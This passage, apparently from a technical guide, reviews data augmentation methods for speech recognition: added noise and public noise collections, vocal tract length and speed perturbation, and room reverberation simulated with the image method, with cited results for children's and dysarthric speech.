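The procedure does not simulate the room's reverberation, which the section on simulating room reverberation covers. It also leaves out the Lombard effect, the way people raise their voices over noise, which no scale factor can reproduce.

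### Sources of noise

The easiest noise to obtain comes from a random number generator. Gaussian noise adds an independent random value to each sample, producing a steady hiss with equal power at all frequencies. Pink noise has less power at higher frequencies, so that each octave has the same total power. It sounds more like traffic or ventilation but is just as steady.

Noise recorded in a real place has that place's spectrum and also its events, such as passing cars and clattering plates. Overlapping recordings of separate talkers produces babble, the sound of many people talking at once. *Towards noise-robust speech inversion through multi-task learning with speech enhancement* (2026) describes a version with 5 to 20 talkers. It takes the training and test voices from different speech collections, a sensible precaution against testing on voices used in training. Music is also common,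 though comparisons that isolate its effect on recognition are hard to find.

A team with some audio from the target conditions can extract noise from the pauses between words and add it to the training data. Hartmann, Ng and colleagues did this in *Two-Stage Data Augmentation for Low-Resourced Speech Recognition* (2016), using recordings from earlier stages of the same data-collection programme. Training on two extra noisy copies of about 40 hours of Amharic speech lowered WER from 44.2% to 43.4%. Preliminary experiments with noise from other sources gave similar results, so the closer match may not have mattered much. However, the Amharic training recordings were already noisy, so there was less to gain from adding noise.

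The method relies on a detector that separates speech from everything else. *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (2026) states the assumption that the remaining segments carry no speech information. This assumption is doubtful in an echoing meeting room, because the start of a pause still contains the echo of the last word.

Most teams without target audio will start from a public collection. *MUSAN* (Snyder, Chen and Povey, 2015) is one of the most widely used. *ICASSP 2021 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (Reddy, Dubey and colleagues, 2020) presents a much larger one, assembled for the DNS Challenge, a contest in cleaning up noisy calls. *VAANI Noise Event Dataset* (J, Basu and colleagues, 2026) compares such collections and points out what they lack.

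| Collection | Contents | What it under-represents |
|---|---|---|
| MUSAN | About 6 hours of noise, 42.5 of music and 60 of speech | Noise itself, music outside Western genres, speech in languages other than English (about 10 hours) |
| AudioSet | Over 2 million ten-second YouTube clips in 527 classes | Rare sounds: over a million clips contain music or speech, while some classes have fewer than 200 |
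| DNS Challenge | 181 hours of noise in about 150 classes | Babble, since the builders removed clips with any speech |
| WHAM! | About 80 hours from cafés, bars and offices | Places outside the San Francisco Bay Area |
| iNoise | Ten kinds of Indian environment, such as autorickshaws and railway stations | Noise recorded together with speech |

The size of a collection can be misleading. Only 6 of MUSAN's 109 hours of audio are noise in the ordinary sense. The DNS Challenge set has thirty times as much noise, but a recogniser trained with it alone will get no examples of speech with other voices in the background.

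J and colleagues also labelled the noises in 122 hours of speech recorded on mobile devices across India. They kept only recordings with some noise, and 31% of these had animal sounds, 25% traffic and 16% babies or children. Short human sounds such as coughs and lip smacks were the most common, at 38%, and lasted 0.42 seconds on average. The speech and noise in these recordings reached the same microphone in the same place, whereas the noise in an artificial mixture was usually recorded with a different microphone in a different room.

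### From training noise to unfamiliar noise

In *NOPE-HYPE*, Patel, Behera and Sharma (September 2026) compared five training conditions. They fine-tuned two large pretrained speech models, Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, on the same 50 hours of English speech with Hindi translations. The speech was either clean or mixed with Gaussian noise, pink noise, recorded noise from 12 environments, or noise from a simulator. Because the models output Hindi, the WER measures differences from a reference translation and is higher than it would be for transcription.

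| Noise in training | SeamlessM4T WER (%) | Whisper WER (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 43.2 | 57.2 |
| Gaussian | 44.7 | 62.7 |
| Pink | 43.1 | 57.0 |
| Recorded | 42.9 | 55.6 |
| Simulated | 42.2 | 55.5 |

Adding Gaussian noise to the training data made both models perform worse than adding none, and pink noise had little effect. Recorded and simulated noise gave similar, small gains. Patel and colleagues tested on clean speech, recorded noise and simulated noise, but they don't specify which test produced these scores.

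The models were tested on environments already represented in their training data. The recorded noise came from 12 environments in the DEMAND collection, and the simulator derived its settings from recordings in the same collection. Patel and colleagues do not mention keeping any environments out of training. Their results support replacing noise recordings with synthetic noise fitted to them, but provide little evidence about environments that neither the recordings nor the simulator covered.

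In *ASR Under Noise*, Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025) trained four sizes of Whisper on about 60 hours each of Javanese and Sundanese, with AudioSet noise at SNRs from -20 to 20 decibels, and tested them on eight classes of noise absent from training. For Large-v3, the largest model, training with noise cut the average WER on Sundanese at negative SNRs from 79.9% to 41.4%. WER on clean speech rose slightly, from 3.7% to 4.1%.

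The same model's WER on Javanese at negative SNRs rose from 100.8% to 115.0%. Nearly all of the harm came at -20 decibels, where noise has 100 times the power of speech and WER rose from 119% to 219%. At -10 decibels, WER fell from 98.3% to 68.5%. Training on unintelligible examples may have led the model to guess, although the Sundanese model was trained on the same range of SNRs and improved even at -20 decibels.

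The held-out noise may have resembled the training noise. The test included pink noise, booms and public spaces, while the training data included white noise, static, bangs and speech babble. Pranida and colleagues also mixed in the test noise artificially, using the same formula as in training, so the results would not reveal a flaw in the formula. SpecAugment, which blanks out random stretches of time and frequency in clean recordings, achieved part of the gain without any added noise, lowering the Sundanese figure to 67.6%.

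Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, measured how much training with noise helps as the test noise becomes less familiar. Their models recognise single spoken commands, which is easier than transcription. The best noise-trained model that used spectrograms misrecognised 4.8% of commands with noise clips from its training set, 5.5% with new clips of the same kinds and 6.1% with noise from MUSAN. The best model with clean training had error rates of 13.2%, 15.0% and 12.5%, so training with noise roughly halved the errors on the least familiar noise. On clean commands from a different speech collection, however, the best error rate rose from 2.8% to 5.4%.

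All of these tests used artificial mixtures. In *SimClass*, Attia, Liu and Espy-Wilson (2025) tested on real classroom recordings, which makes their comparison more relevant to a team about to deploy a system. The main noise in a classroom is other children talking, and no public collection of children's babble existed, so they built a virtual classroom in a game engine, played children's speech from 20 points in it and recorded 50 hours of babble. They then trained recognisers on the same classroom-style speech, each with a different type of noise added, and tested them on recordings from two sets of real classrooms.

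Without added noise, WER was 38.6% in one set and 40.0% in the other. Adult babble lowered it to 35.1% and 36.6%, and the purpose-built classroom noise lowered it to 32.9% and 35.7%. A general mixture of adult babble, cars, air conditioning, cafés, trains and traffic did just as well, at 32.6% and 35.6%. Traffic is not typical of a classroom, so the variety of noise seems to have made up for the mismatch. This is useful to the meeting-room team, which can collect many kinds of noise more easily than it can accurately model rooms it has never seen.

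### Beyond additive noise

Training with noise might also make a recogniser more robust to other problems, such as echo or a poor telephone line. *Learning Noise-Invariant Representations for Robust Speech Recognition* (Liang, Huang and Lipton, 2018) was an early test of this idea. It trained a recogniser on 960 hours of audiobooks, with and without noisy copies made from MUSAN. It also tried a stronger method that penalises the network whenever its internal activity differs between a clean recording and its noisy copy. Results were measured by character error rate, which is calculated like WER but counts characters instead of words.

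| Test condition | Clean training (%) | With noisy copies (%) | With noisy copies and penalty (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean speech | 6.5 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| MUSAN noise at 6 dB | 27.8 | 10.8 | 5.7 |
| Overlapping speech at 6 dB | 91.5 | 32.0 | 14.1 |
| Overlapping speech at 12 dB | 77.8 | 15.2 | 6.8 |
| Room echo | 24.1 | 21.0 | 13.8 |
| 8 kHz telephone audio | 14.2 | 12.2 | 6.4 |
| Volume raised by 6 dB | 6.5 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
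| Volume lowered by 6 dB | 6.5 | 6.3 | 3.5 |

Training on noisy copies helped greatly with overlapping speech but only a little with echo or telephone audio. Liang and colleagues classed all three as outside the training conditions, but MUSAN contains 60 hours of speech, so the recogniser had already trained with voices in the background. Changes in volume barely affected these three models, which suggests that turning a mixture down to avoid clipping does no harm.

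The penalty lowered the error rate in every condition, including clean speech, so the lower error rate with echo partly reflects a better recogniser overall. Echo still raised that recogniser's error rate from 3.3% to 13.8%.

Newer systems seem to have the same limitation. *EchoDistill* (2026) describes training an audio language model, which takes sound as input and answers in text, to respond to noisy audio as it would to clean audio. At -10 decibels, accuracy rose by 6 percentage points, but by only 2 points when the training data didn't include that kind of noise. Accuracy fell by about half a point across 15 distortions other than added noise, including echo, filtering and clipping, so a team that expects echo has to simulate it as well.

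### Spectrum, variation over time and speech

Noises can resemble each other in their spectrum, in how they vary over time and in whether they contain speech. A rough match in spectrum seems to be enough. Patel and colleagues summarised each of their 12 environments by its average spectrum and searched for the few that best represented the rest. Three of them, a café, a laundry room and a car, came within about 2 decibels of all the others. When they fitted the simulator to one of the three and kept the best of nine settings, WER with recorded noise was almost the same for each, at 43.8%, 43.2% and 43.8%. Only Gaussian noise, which has far too much power at high frequencies, clearly failed.

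The evidence on variation over time is weaker. Patel and colleagues' simulator starts from steady noise with the right spectrum, then makes its loudness drift, adds short bursts and mixes in snippets of talk. SeamlessM4T had a WER of 46.5% on noisy speech with only the steady noise, compared with 44.6% with the full simulator. In a separate comparison, adding the talk reduced WER by a similar amount, from 46.4% to 45.0%, so drift and bursts may have contributed little. Intermittent and continuous talk gave almost the same results.

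Brief sounds on their own are poor training material. Baranger and Maison found that training with vehicle and motor noise improved average performance on MUSAN noise, while training with gunshots and explosions did not. They used only nine impulsive sounds, so a wider range might do better. It makes sense for the meeting-room team to add door slams and coughs to steadier noise.

Whether the added noise contains speech makes the largest difference. Hooper, Tambe and Wei (2021), in *Quantifying and Maximizing the Benefits of Back-End Noise Adaption*, placed talkers and noises in simulated rooms and tested a recogniser against competing talkers. WER was 40.7% with clean training, 37.5% after training with household noise, 36.5% with kitchen noise and 19.2% with competing talkers.

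A broad mixture of noises in five other simulated rooms did almost as well, at 19.6%, even though Hooper and colleagues did not deliberately add competing talkers to it. Echo alone can't explain this, because the household and kitchen data also used simulated rooms. The greater variety may have helped, or the noise recordings may have contained enough voices.

Unlike other noises, a background voice also teaches the recogniser to ignore the weaker of two voices, because the transcript in all of these experiments contains only the main talker's words. In a meeting, the weaker voice may be a participant at the far end of the table whose words belong in the transcript. Babble from many talkers is safer for the meeting-room team than one or two intelligible voices, because it prepares the recogniser for background murmur without teaching it to skip people who are far away.

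## Warping the voice and changing its speed

Vocal tract length perturbation (VTLP) and speed perturbation alter the speaker's voice and take little compute. VTLP stretches or compresses the frequency axis of the speech, and speed perturbation plays the recording a little faster or slower. Adding noise or echo doesn't change the voice, because both act on speech after it leaves the mouth. If the meeting-room team has headset recordings from 200 people, every noisy copy still contains one of the same 200 voices.

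### How the vocal tract sets the resonances

The vocal folds produce a buzz made up of a fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch, and harmonics at whole-number multiples of it. The vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips, amplifies some frequencies more than others. The frequencies it amplifies most are its resonances, or formants, which largely determine which vowel a listener hears.

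A simple model treats the vocal tract as a uniform tube of length L, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. If c is the speed of sound, the resonances are

$$F_n = \frac{(2n-1)\,c}{4L}, \qquad n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

With c at 350 metres per second, a tract of 17.5 centimetres has resonances at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 hertz, and a tract of 14 centimetres has them at 625, 1,875 and 3,125 hertz. Multiplying all the longer tract's resonances by 17.5/14 = 1.25 gives the shorter tract's. Real vocal tracts aren't uniform, and the tongue reshapes them for every sound, but the rule still holds when one speaker's tract is a shortened copy of another's. This is a reasonable approximation for many pairs of adults.

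Pitch depends on the vocal folds rather than the length of the vocal tract, so people with similar resonances can have quite different pitch. This is a problem for methods that scale pitch and resonances by the same factor.

### Vocal tract length perturbation

Speech engineers first used this relation to remove differences between speakers. Vocal tract length normalisation estimates a warp factor for each speaker and shifts the speech towards an average voice. Navdeep Jaitly and Geoffrey Hinton reversed the idea in *Vocal Tract Length Perturbation (VTLP) Improves Speech Recognition* (2013). They drew a random warp factor α for each training utterance, typically between 0.9 and 1.1, and moved each frequency f to

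$$G(f) = \begin{cases} \alpha f & \text{if } f \le F_{hi}\,\dfrac{\min(\alpha,1)}{\alpha} \\[2ex] \dfrac{S}{2} - \dfrac{S/2 - F_{hi}\min(\alpha,1)}{S/2 - F_{hi}\min(\alpha,1)/\alpha}\left(\dfrac{S}{2} - f\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

S is the sampling rate, so S/2 is the highest frequency the recording can represent, and F_hi is a boundary set above the main resonances. The upper line of the formula scales the part of the spectrum that contains those resonances. The lower line squeezes or stretches the rest so that the top frequency stays at S/2. Without the lower line, a factor of 1.1 would push everything above 7,273 hertz past the 8,000 hertz limit of a recording sampled at 16 kHz.

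For example, with a sampling rate of 16 kHz, a warp factor of 1.1 and a boundary of 4,800 hertz, plain scaling applies up to 4,800/1.1, or about 4,364 hertz, so 1,000 hertz moves to 1,100. For 6,000 hertz, the fraction in the lower line is 3,200/3,636, or 0.88, and the new frequency is 8,000 − 0.88 × 2,000 = 6,240 hertz. *Multi-Task Learning for Non-Canonical Phoneme Recognition via Articulatory Feature Decomposition* (2026) still uses the 4,800 hertz boundary, for atypical speech.

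Jaitly and Hinton tested VTLP on TIMIT, a small collection of read English sentences with a label for every speech sound. VTLP reduced the share of wrongly recognised sounds by an average of 0.65 percentage points for ordinary deep networks and 1.0 point for a convolutional network. They also warped each test recording in several ways and averaged the network's predictions, so some of the gain may have come from averaging rather than training.

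Builders should check which way a program applies the factor. In the formula above, a factor over 1 raises the resonances, but some authors define the warped spectrum as Y(f) = X(αf), which makes a factor over 1 lower them. The difference hardly matters for a range centred on 1, but it reverses the effect of a range meant to make adults sound like children.

VTLP is usually applied in the filter bank, the set of overlapping frequency bands in which a recogniser measures the energy of the sound. Moving the centres of these bands takes almost no computation, but by that stage there is no waveform left to convolve with a room impulse response. If the room is simulated beforehand, VTLP warps the noise along with the voice. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Vocal Tract Length Perturbation*, instead warped the spectrum in short overlapping windows, turned each window back into sound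 and added the pieces together. A room simulator can then process the result like any other recording. Windows of 50 milliseconds and warping factors between 0.8 and 1.2 worked best. With a separate language model, their recogniser reached a WER of 2.44% on clean audiobook speech, a record at the time, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the warping from the rest of the system.

### Speed and tempo

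Speed perturbation works directly on the waveform. To speed up a recording by a factor α of 1.1, a program treats its 16,000 samples per second as though they were 17,600, then resamples the sound at the original rate. The new signal is y(t) = x(αt), and its spectrum is

$$Y(f) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,X\!\left(\frac{f}{\alpha}\right)$$

Speeding up a recording by a factor of α multiplies every frequency in it by α and divides its duration by α. With α = 1.1, a five-second sentence with a pitch of 120 hertz and a resonance at 500 hertz becomes about 4.5 seconds long, with a pitch of 132 hertz and a resonance at 550 hertz.

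Tempo change alters only the duration of a recording, leaving pitch and resonances the same, so the result sounds like the same person talking faster or slower. A program cuts the recording into short overlapping blocks and places them closer together or further apart. The usual algorithm shifts each block slightly to where its waveform best lines up with the previous block, which avoids audible breaks.

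In *Audio Augmentation for Speech Recognition* (2015), Ko, Peddinti and colleagues compared these methods on 300 hours of telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection. They trained on the original recordings plus two altered copies, with factors of 0.9 and 1.1. They kept the total training time about equal except in the last row.

| Training data | Duration changes | Resonances change | WER (%) |
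|---|---|---|---:|
| Original only | | | 20.7 |
| With tempo change | yes | no | 20.3 |
| With VTLP | no | yes | 19.9 |
| With VTLP and stretched time | yes | yes | 20.1 |
| With speed perturbation | yes | yes | 19.7 |
| With speed perturbation, trained three times as long | yes | yes | 19.3 |

Speed perturbation did best, although its lead over VTLP at equal training time was only 0.2 points. With longer training, it reduced WER by 6.7% relative to the original. On three other tasks, the relative reductions were 2.0% for Mandarin news, 3.9% for TED talks and 3.2% for audiobooks. Ko and colleagues give the average over the four tasks as 4.3%, but these figures average 4.0%. Slowing a recording to 0.9 of its original speed leaves its highest frequencies empty, but they saw no harm from this.

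These gains are much smaller than those from simulated rooms or noise in the earlier sections, but speed perturbation needs no extra recordings and takes one command in a common audio tool. Ko and colleagues changed the speed before adding echo. Speeding up the audio afterwards would also shorten the room's echo and raise the frequencies of the background noise.

### New speakers or regularisation

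A warped copy of a recording may help because it resembles a speaker who is missing from the training data. It may also help because it differs from the original. Large networks can memorise their training recordings, and varying those recordings makes this harder, whatever the variation imitates. This effect, called regularisation, can improve recognition of many kinds of speech, but it can't be relied on to prepare a system for voices unlike any in its training data.

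Several of Ko and colleagues' results look like the effect of regularisation. With equal training time, their Mandarin system had a WER of 17.56% with speed perturbation and 17.51% without it. Tripling the training time with speed perturbation lowered WER to 17.16%, whereas doubling it without speed perturbation raised WER slightly, to 17.63%. In their ASpIRE system, speed perturbation lowered WER only from 30.8% to 30.7%. The training data already contained simulated echo, and Ko and colleagues suggest that this had varied the recordings enough. Echo doesn't make recordings resemble new speakers, so it could replace speed perturbation only if that resemblance wasn't the main benefit. However, the system's 5,500 hours of training data may already have contained enough different voices.

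A more direct test is to process the recordings without warping them. Thienpondt and Demuynck (2022), in *Transfer Learning for Robust Low-Resource Children's Speech ASR*, trained a recogniser on 7.4 hours of children's speech and 15.5 hours of adult speech, altering only the adult speech. Their warping method converts each recording to a spectrogram and back, which leaves slight distortions. The conversion alone reduced WER on children from 6.79% to 6.27%, while the best version of VTLP reduced it to 5.58%. More than two fifths of VTLP's apparent benefit therefore came from the distortions, which do not simulate any speaker's voice.

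Ogun, Colotte and Vincent (2025), in *An Exhaustive Evaluation of TTS- and VC-based Data Augmentation for ASR*, separated the ingredients by using a speech synthesiser instead of warping. They started with 50 hours of real recordings, which gave a WER of 46.3%, and added 50 hours of synthetic speech in different forms:

- Synthetic speech with the same sentences and the same set of speakers lowered WER to 43.4%.
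- New sentences with the same speakers lowered it to 42.8%.
- New sentences with new speakers lowered it to 42.0%.

Most of the gain came without new words or new voices. The new speakers contributed less than a point, but the real recordings already had 2,457 speakers, which left little variety to add. New speakers might help a smaller collection more. Ogun and colleagues also found that varying the pitch of the synthetic speech didn't help.

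Other results are hard to explain unless resemblance to the unseen speech matters. In the Switchboard comparison, both methods that moved the resonances did better than tempo change. Stronger evidence comes from *Spectral Modification Based Data Augmentation For Improving End-to-End ASR For Children's Speech* (Singh, Sailor and colleagues, 2022), which trained recognisers on 100 hours of adult audiobooks and tested them on adults and children. It compared VTLP with a warp that moves each of the first four resonances by its own random factor, within ranges typical of children. All the systems also used SpecAugment, which blanks out parts of the recording.

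| Added to SpecAugment | Adults, clean (%) | Adults, harder (%) | Children (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 10.7 | 27.1 | 36.1 |
| VTLP | 10.1 | 25.9 | 34.3 |
| Child-like warp of each resonance | 10.1 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| Both, with varied resonance strength | 9.7 | 25.0 | 32.2 |

The child-like warp was no better than VTLP for adults, but it lowered WER for children by a further 1.4 points. If regularisation alone explained the gain, both groups should have benefited about equally.

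Researchers also disagree about whether a resampled voice counts as a new speaker. *An Investigation on Speaker Augmentation for End-to-End Speaker Extraction* (2025) treats resampled voices as "pseudo-speakers" and describes the method as popular and highly effective for training systems that identify people by voice. *Improving Code-Switching Speech Recognition with TTS Data Augmentation* (2026) says that speed perturbation preserves the speaker's identity. In its experiments, adding speed-perturbed copies to 100 hours of real mixed-language speech gave an error rate of 13.4%, while adding 300 hours of synthetic speech in hundreds of voices gave 12.6%. The number of voices may not explain the whole difference, because the synthetic set was also larger than the roughly 200 hours that two speed-altered copies would provide.

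On balance, warping probably does some of both, and resemblance matters more when the users' voices are absent from the training data. When those voices are present, the choice of method seems to make little difference. Fan, Shankar and Alwan (2024), in *Benchmarking Children's ASR with Supervised and Self-supervised Speech Foundation Models*, trained the small version of Whisper further on 133 hours of children's speech. Without augmentation, this training lowered WER from 13.4% to 9.3%. Adding pitch change, spectral warping (VTLP), speed change or SpecAugment lowered it to between 8.8% and 9.0%, although SpecAugment does not imitate any speaker. Combining two methods brought no further gain. On the development recordings, pitch change and VTLP did slightly worse than no augmentation.

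### Children's voices

Suppose a child's pitch is twice a man's and the child's resonances are 1.3 times as high. Speeding up the man's speech by a factor of 1.3 puts the resonances in the right place but leaves the pitch far too low. It also makes the speech 30% faster, whereas young children tend to speak more slowly than adults. *Acoustics of children's speech* (1999), based on recordings of 436 children and 56 adults, reports that the durations of speech sounds reach adult levels only around age 12. To make adults sound more like children, *Zero-Shot KWS for Children's Speech using Layer-Wise Features from SSL Models* (2025) multiplies pitch by 1.2 and speaking rate by 0.8. Speed perturbation can't do this because it always raises or lowers pitch and rate together.

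Even within one child, the resonances don't all differ from an adult's by the same factor. Lee, Potamianos and Narayanan (1997) found that boys' resonances change in parallel with the growth of the vocal tract, while girls' show no clear linear trend. *ChildAugment* (2024) suggests that children's resonances may differ unevenly from adults' because the cavities of the vocal tract are not yet fully developed. The differences may be large, judging by the child-like warp that Singh and colleagues used, which raises the lowest resonance by 18% to 67% but the fourth by at most 18%.

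Thienpondt and Demuynck addressed the mismatch between pitch and resonances. They modeled the spectrum of speech as a product, Y(f) = S(f)V(f), where S is the buzz from the vocal folds and V is the effect of the vocal tract. V varies smoothly with frequency, so they estimated it by smoothing the spectrum, then divided it out to obtain S. They warped each part by its own random factor and multiplied the results. With both factors between 1 and 1.3, WER on children fell to 4.86%, compared with 5.58% for the best VTLP, which used factors up to 1.2. Extending VTLP's range to 1.3 raised its WER to 6.22%, hardly better than the conversion without warping. The separate factors kept improving results up to 1.3, and their advantage over VTLP was largest for the youngest children.

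Part of the difficulty comes from high pitch. A voice with a pitch of 300 hertz has harmonics only every 300 hertz, so a resonance that falls between two of them barely shows in the spectrum. Raising the pitch of adult training speech exposes the recogniser to these more widely spaced harmonics. *Data Augmentation For Children's Speech Recognition* (2020) reports the best results from raising adult pitch by 250 to 370 cents (hundredths of a semitone), or about 16% to 24%.

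No kind of warping lowers WER nearly as much as real recordings do. When Singh and colleagues added 50 hours of children's speech to the training data, WER on children fell from 36.1% to 7.7%. Adding VTLP made no consistent further difference, and their full method lowered WER only to 7.4%. Warping imitates only the physiological differences between children and adults, but children also differ in what they say and how well they pronounce it. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) separates physiological causes of errors from cognitive ones, such as pronunciation skill, and external ones, such as noise and difficult words.

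Speech synthesis can add new sentences as well as new voices. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) used one short clip from each of 80 children to synthesise 16,000 sentences in their voices. The children had been telling stories from pictures, and the sentences came from transcripts of such stories. Training Whisper further on the synthetic speech lowered WER on other children telling stories from 19.8% to 16.4%. Training it on 9.5 hours of real recordings instead lowered WER to 8.8%, so the synthetic speech gave about 30% of the improvement that real speech did. Adding the synthetic speech to the real recordings gave no further improvement.

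The choice of text affected accuracy more than the choice of voices. Training on sentences from the stories, spoken in the cloned voices of children from a different collection, gave a WER of 17.7%. Training on transcripts of science lessons, spoken in the storytellers' cloned voices, gave 24.5%, which was worse than no extra training. Increasing the number of cloned voices from 5 to 80 had almost no effect on recognition of the stories. The method also requires recordings from the kind of speaker the system will serve, and its best version needs their transcripts, so a team without target data can't use it.

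### Speaking rate and articulation

Speed perturbation and tempo change shorten every sound by the same factor, whereas people who talk fast usually shorten vowels more than consonants, cut their pauses and run words together, so that "did you" may come out as "didja". Speeding up a headset recording of a carefully pronounced "did you" by 10% doesn't turn it into "didja". *The NTNU System at the Interspeech 2020 Non-Native Children's Speech ASR Challenge* (2020) describes changing the speed of individual words as well as whole utterances. This makes the rhythm less regular, but it still shortens all the sounds within a word by the same factor.

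The mismatch is greater in dysarthria, a disorder in which damage to the nervous system makes the muscles of speech hard to control. Geng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Data Augmentation Techniques for Disordered Speech Recognition*, worked with recordings of single words from 16 people with dysarthria and 13 without. They altered the healthy speech to match each person with dysarthria, using the factor

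$$F = \frac{\text{average sound duration of healthy speakers}}{\text{average sound duration of the target speaker}}$$

If healthy speakers take 100 milliseconds per sound and the target speaker takes 160, the speed factor F is 100/160, or 0.625, which slows the healthy speech to 62.5% of its original speed. The disordered speech was altered with general factors such as 0.9 and 1.1.

| Method | WER with altered healthy speech added (%) | WER with altered disordered speech added (%) |
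|---|---:|---:|
| Tempo change | 31.77 | 30.90 |
| VTLP | 30.35 | 29.97 |
| Speed perturbation | 29.92 | 29.79 |

Without any altered speech in training, WER was 31.45%. Adding healthy speech slowed by tempo change made recognition slightly worse, even though tempo change seems the most realistic way to imitate slow speech because it leaves the voice unchanged. Speed perturbation, which also lowers pitch and resonances when it slows speech, improved recognition, so the gain evidently didn't come from matching the average speaking rate.

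Speed perturbation of both kinds of speech lowered WER to 28.53%, and also adapting the recogniser to each speaker lowered it further to 26.37%. Speaker adaptation alone gave 28.29%. For the speakers who were hardest to understand, speed perturbation reduced WER only from 69.8% to 66.3%, a relative reduction of 5%, compared with 19% for moderately intelligible speakers. Geng and colleagues left imprecise articulation to future work. Changing the speed cannot turn a clear "t" into the blurred one that a speaker with weak tongue control produces. The test also used the same 16 speakers as the training data, so it provides little evidence of how well the recogniser would work for new speakers.

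Folkertsma, Tienkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer*, tested on unfamiliar speakers. They had Dutch recordings from 11 patients, whose surgery can change the shape of the mouth, and held out each patient in turn. Training the largest Whisper model further on the other patients gave a WER of 19.6%. Adding speed perturbation gave 19.5%, and VTLP gave 19.8%. Synthetic speech with new sentences lowered WER to 17.3%, possibly because it added more varied wording. The speed test was narrow, since it only slowed healthy speakers' speech to 0.9 times its original speed. Even so, a large recogniser already trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech may gain little from mild warping.

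A recogniser trained on synthetic speech may learn peculiarities of the synthesiser. In *CANDOR*, Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026) described a collection of dysarthric and healthy speech in 17 languages and tested recognisers trained on a mixture of real and artificial recordings. Their Mandarin model had a character error rate of 4.72% on held-out synthetic speech, but 33.73% on real dysarthric speech. The artificial recordings came from voice conversion and voice synthesis, not from VTLP or speed perturbation, so the result is not evidence that warping fails.

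The sevenfold gap also reflects differences in the speakers' health, not just the difference between synthetic and real speech, because the synthetic test imitated healthy voices. The figure for real speech comes from only seven people, one of whom supplied 5,443 of the 7,492 recordings, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 60%. Comparing two stages of training is more informative. Adding synthetic speech to the Mandarin model's training lowered its error rate by 3.28 points on the synthetic test but changed it by only 0.11 points on real speech, too little to distinguish from chance.

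An earlier version of the evaluation hid the problem completely. Incorrect file paths kept the testing program from opening the real dysarthric recordings in eight languages, and it skipped them without warning. Muller and colleagues point out that such a program still produces a score, but for the wrong group of speakers. A simple safeguard is to count the real recordings that contributed to each score before comparing scores.

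## Simulating room reverberation

Adding noise and warping voices does not simulate reverberation, the echo of the room. In the experiments described earlier, training with added noise did little to prepare recognisers for echo, so the meeting-room team has to simulate it separately. The usual method is to compute room impulse responses (RIRs) for imaginary rooms and convolve the headset recordings with them. In one well-known study, simulated rooms alone cut WER on real distant speech by more than a quarter, but in another, most of the gap between headset and distant microphone remained.

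### The three parts of a room impulse response

A room impulse response (RIR) consists of the direct sound, the early reflections and the late tail. The direct sound travels straight from the mouth to the microphone and loses 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The early reflections have bounced off one or a few surfaces and arrive within about 50 milliseconds of the direct sound. After that, reflections arrive so close together that they merge into a smoothly decaying tail.

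Early reflections mostly help recognition. A recogniser typically analyses sound in windows of 25 milliseconds or more, so a reflection that arrives a few milliseconds after the direct sound usually falls in the same window. It changes the loudness and the balance of frequencies, but the window still contains the same speech sound. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues state that early reflections benefit both human listeners and recognisers, and that speech with them is easier to understand than the direct sound alone.

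Reverberation harms recognition through its late tail, which carries energy from one speech sound into the next. The reverberation time (RT60) measures how long sound takes to decay by 60 decibels. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues give 0.3 to 0.7 seconds as typical of living rooms, and *JHU ASpIRE System* (Peddinti, Chen and colleagues, 2015) gives 0.2 to 1 second for offices. At an RT60 of 0.6 seconds, the echo of a loud vowel is only 10 decibels weaker than the vowel 100 milliseconds after it stops, which is enough to drown out a consonant 20 decibels weaker than the vowel. The interference also changes with every word, so a recogniser can't learn to subtract it as it might a steady hum.

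A recogniser can partly compensate for reverberation if its input includes enough of the preceding sound. Peddinti and colleagues got their best results on reverberant speech with an input span of about 280 milliseconds, compared with about 220 milliseconds for speech without reverberation.

### The image method

Measuring RIRs requires taking a loudspeaker and microphones into every room, so most generators compute them instead. Allen and Berkley of Bell Laboratories published the standard procedure, with a short computer program, in *Image method for efficiently simulating small-room acoustics* (1979). They wanted to study how reverberation in offices affects listeners.

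The method treats walls as mirrors. A reflection from a flat, hard wall reaches the microphone exactly as if it had come in a straight line from a copy of the talker behind the wall. A rectangular room has six surfaces, and each copy has further copies in the other surfaces, so the images form a regular lattice that extends in every direction. The program then has only straight lines to deal with:

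1. Choose the room's dimensions, the positions of the talker and microphone, and a reflection coefficient β for each surface, the fraction of the sound's amplitude that it reflects.
2. Mirror the talker in every surface, then mirror the images, and continue until the new images are too far away to matter.
3. Compute the distance d from each image to the microphone. Its sound arrives after d/c seconds, where c is the speed of sound.
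4. Compute the strength of each arrival by dividing by the distance and multiplying by β once for every surface that the sound has bounced off.
5. Add a pulse of that strength to the RIR at the nearest sample.
6. Filter out the very lowest frequencies, where the method produces an artefact.

If all six surfaces have the same coefficient and image i stands for a path with g reflections, the result is

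$$h(t) = \sum_i \frac{\beta^{\,g_i}}{4\pi d_i}\;\delta\!\left(t - \frac{d_i}{c}\right)$$

where δ is an ideal click. The talker is the image with g = 0.

This sum solves the wave equation exactly for perfectly rigid walls but only approximately for real ones, because Allen and Berkley assumed that a surface reflects the same fraction of sound at every angle and frequency. They expected no serious problems between 100 and 4,000 hertz in typical offices, as long as β was above 0.7 and neither the talker nor the microphone was close to a wall. The simulated room is also a box with no tables or people in it. Wave-based simulators avoid some of these simplifications by solving the wave equation numerically, and the next section discusses whether the extra accuracy helps recognisers.

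The computation grows quickly with the length of the response, because the number of images within range increases with the cube of the distance. In Allen and Berkley's example room, a 64-millisecond response needed 585 images, while a 256-millisecond response needed 37,500 and took their computer a minute.

### One room worked through

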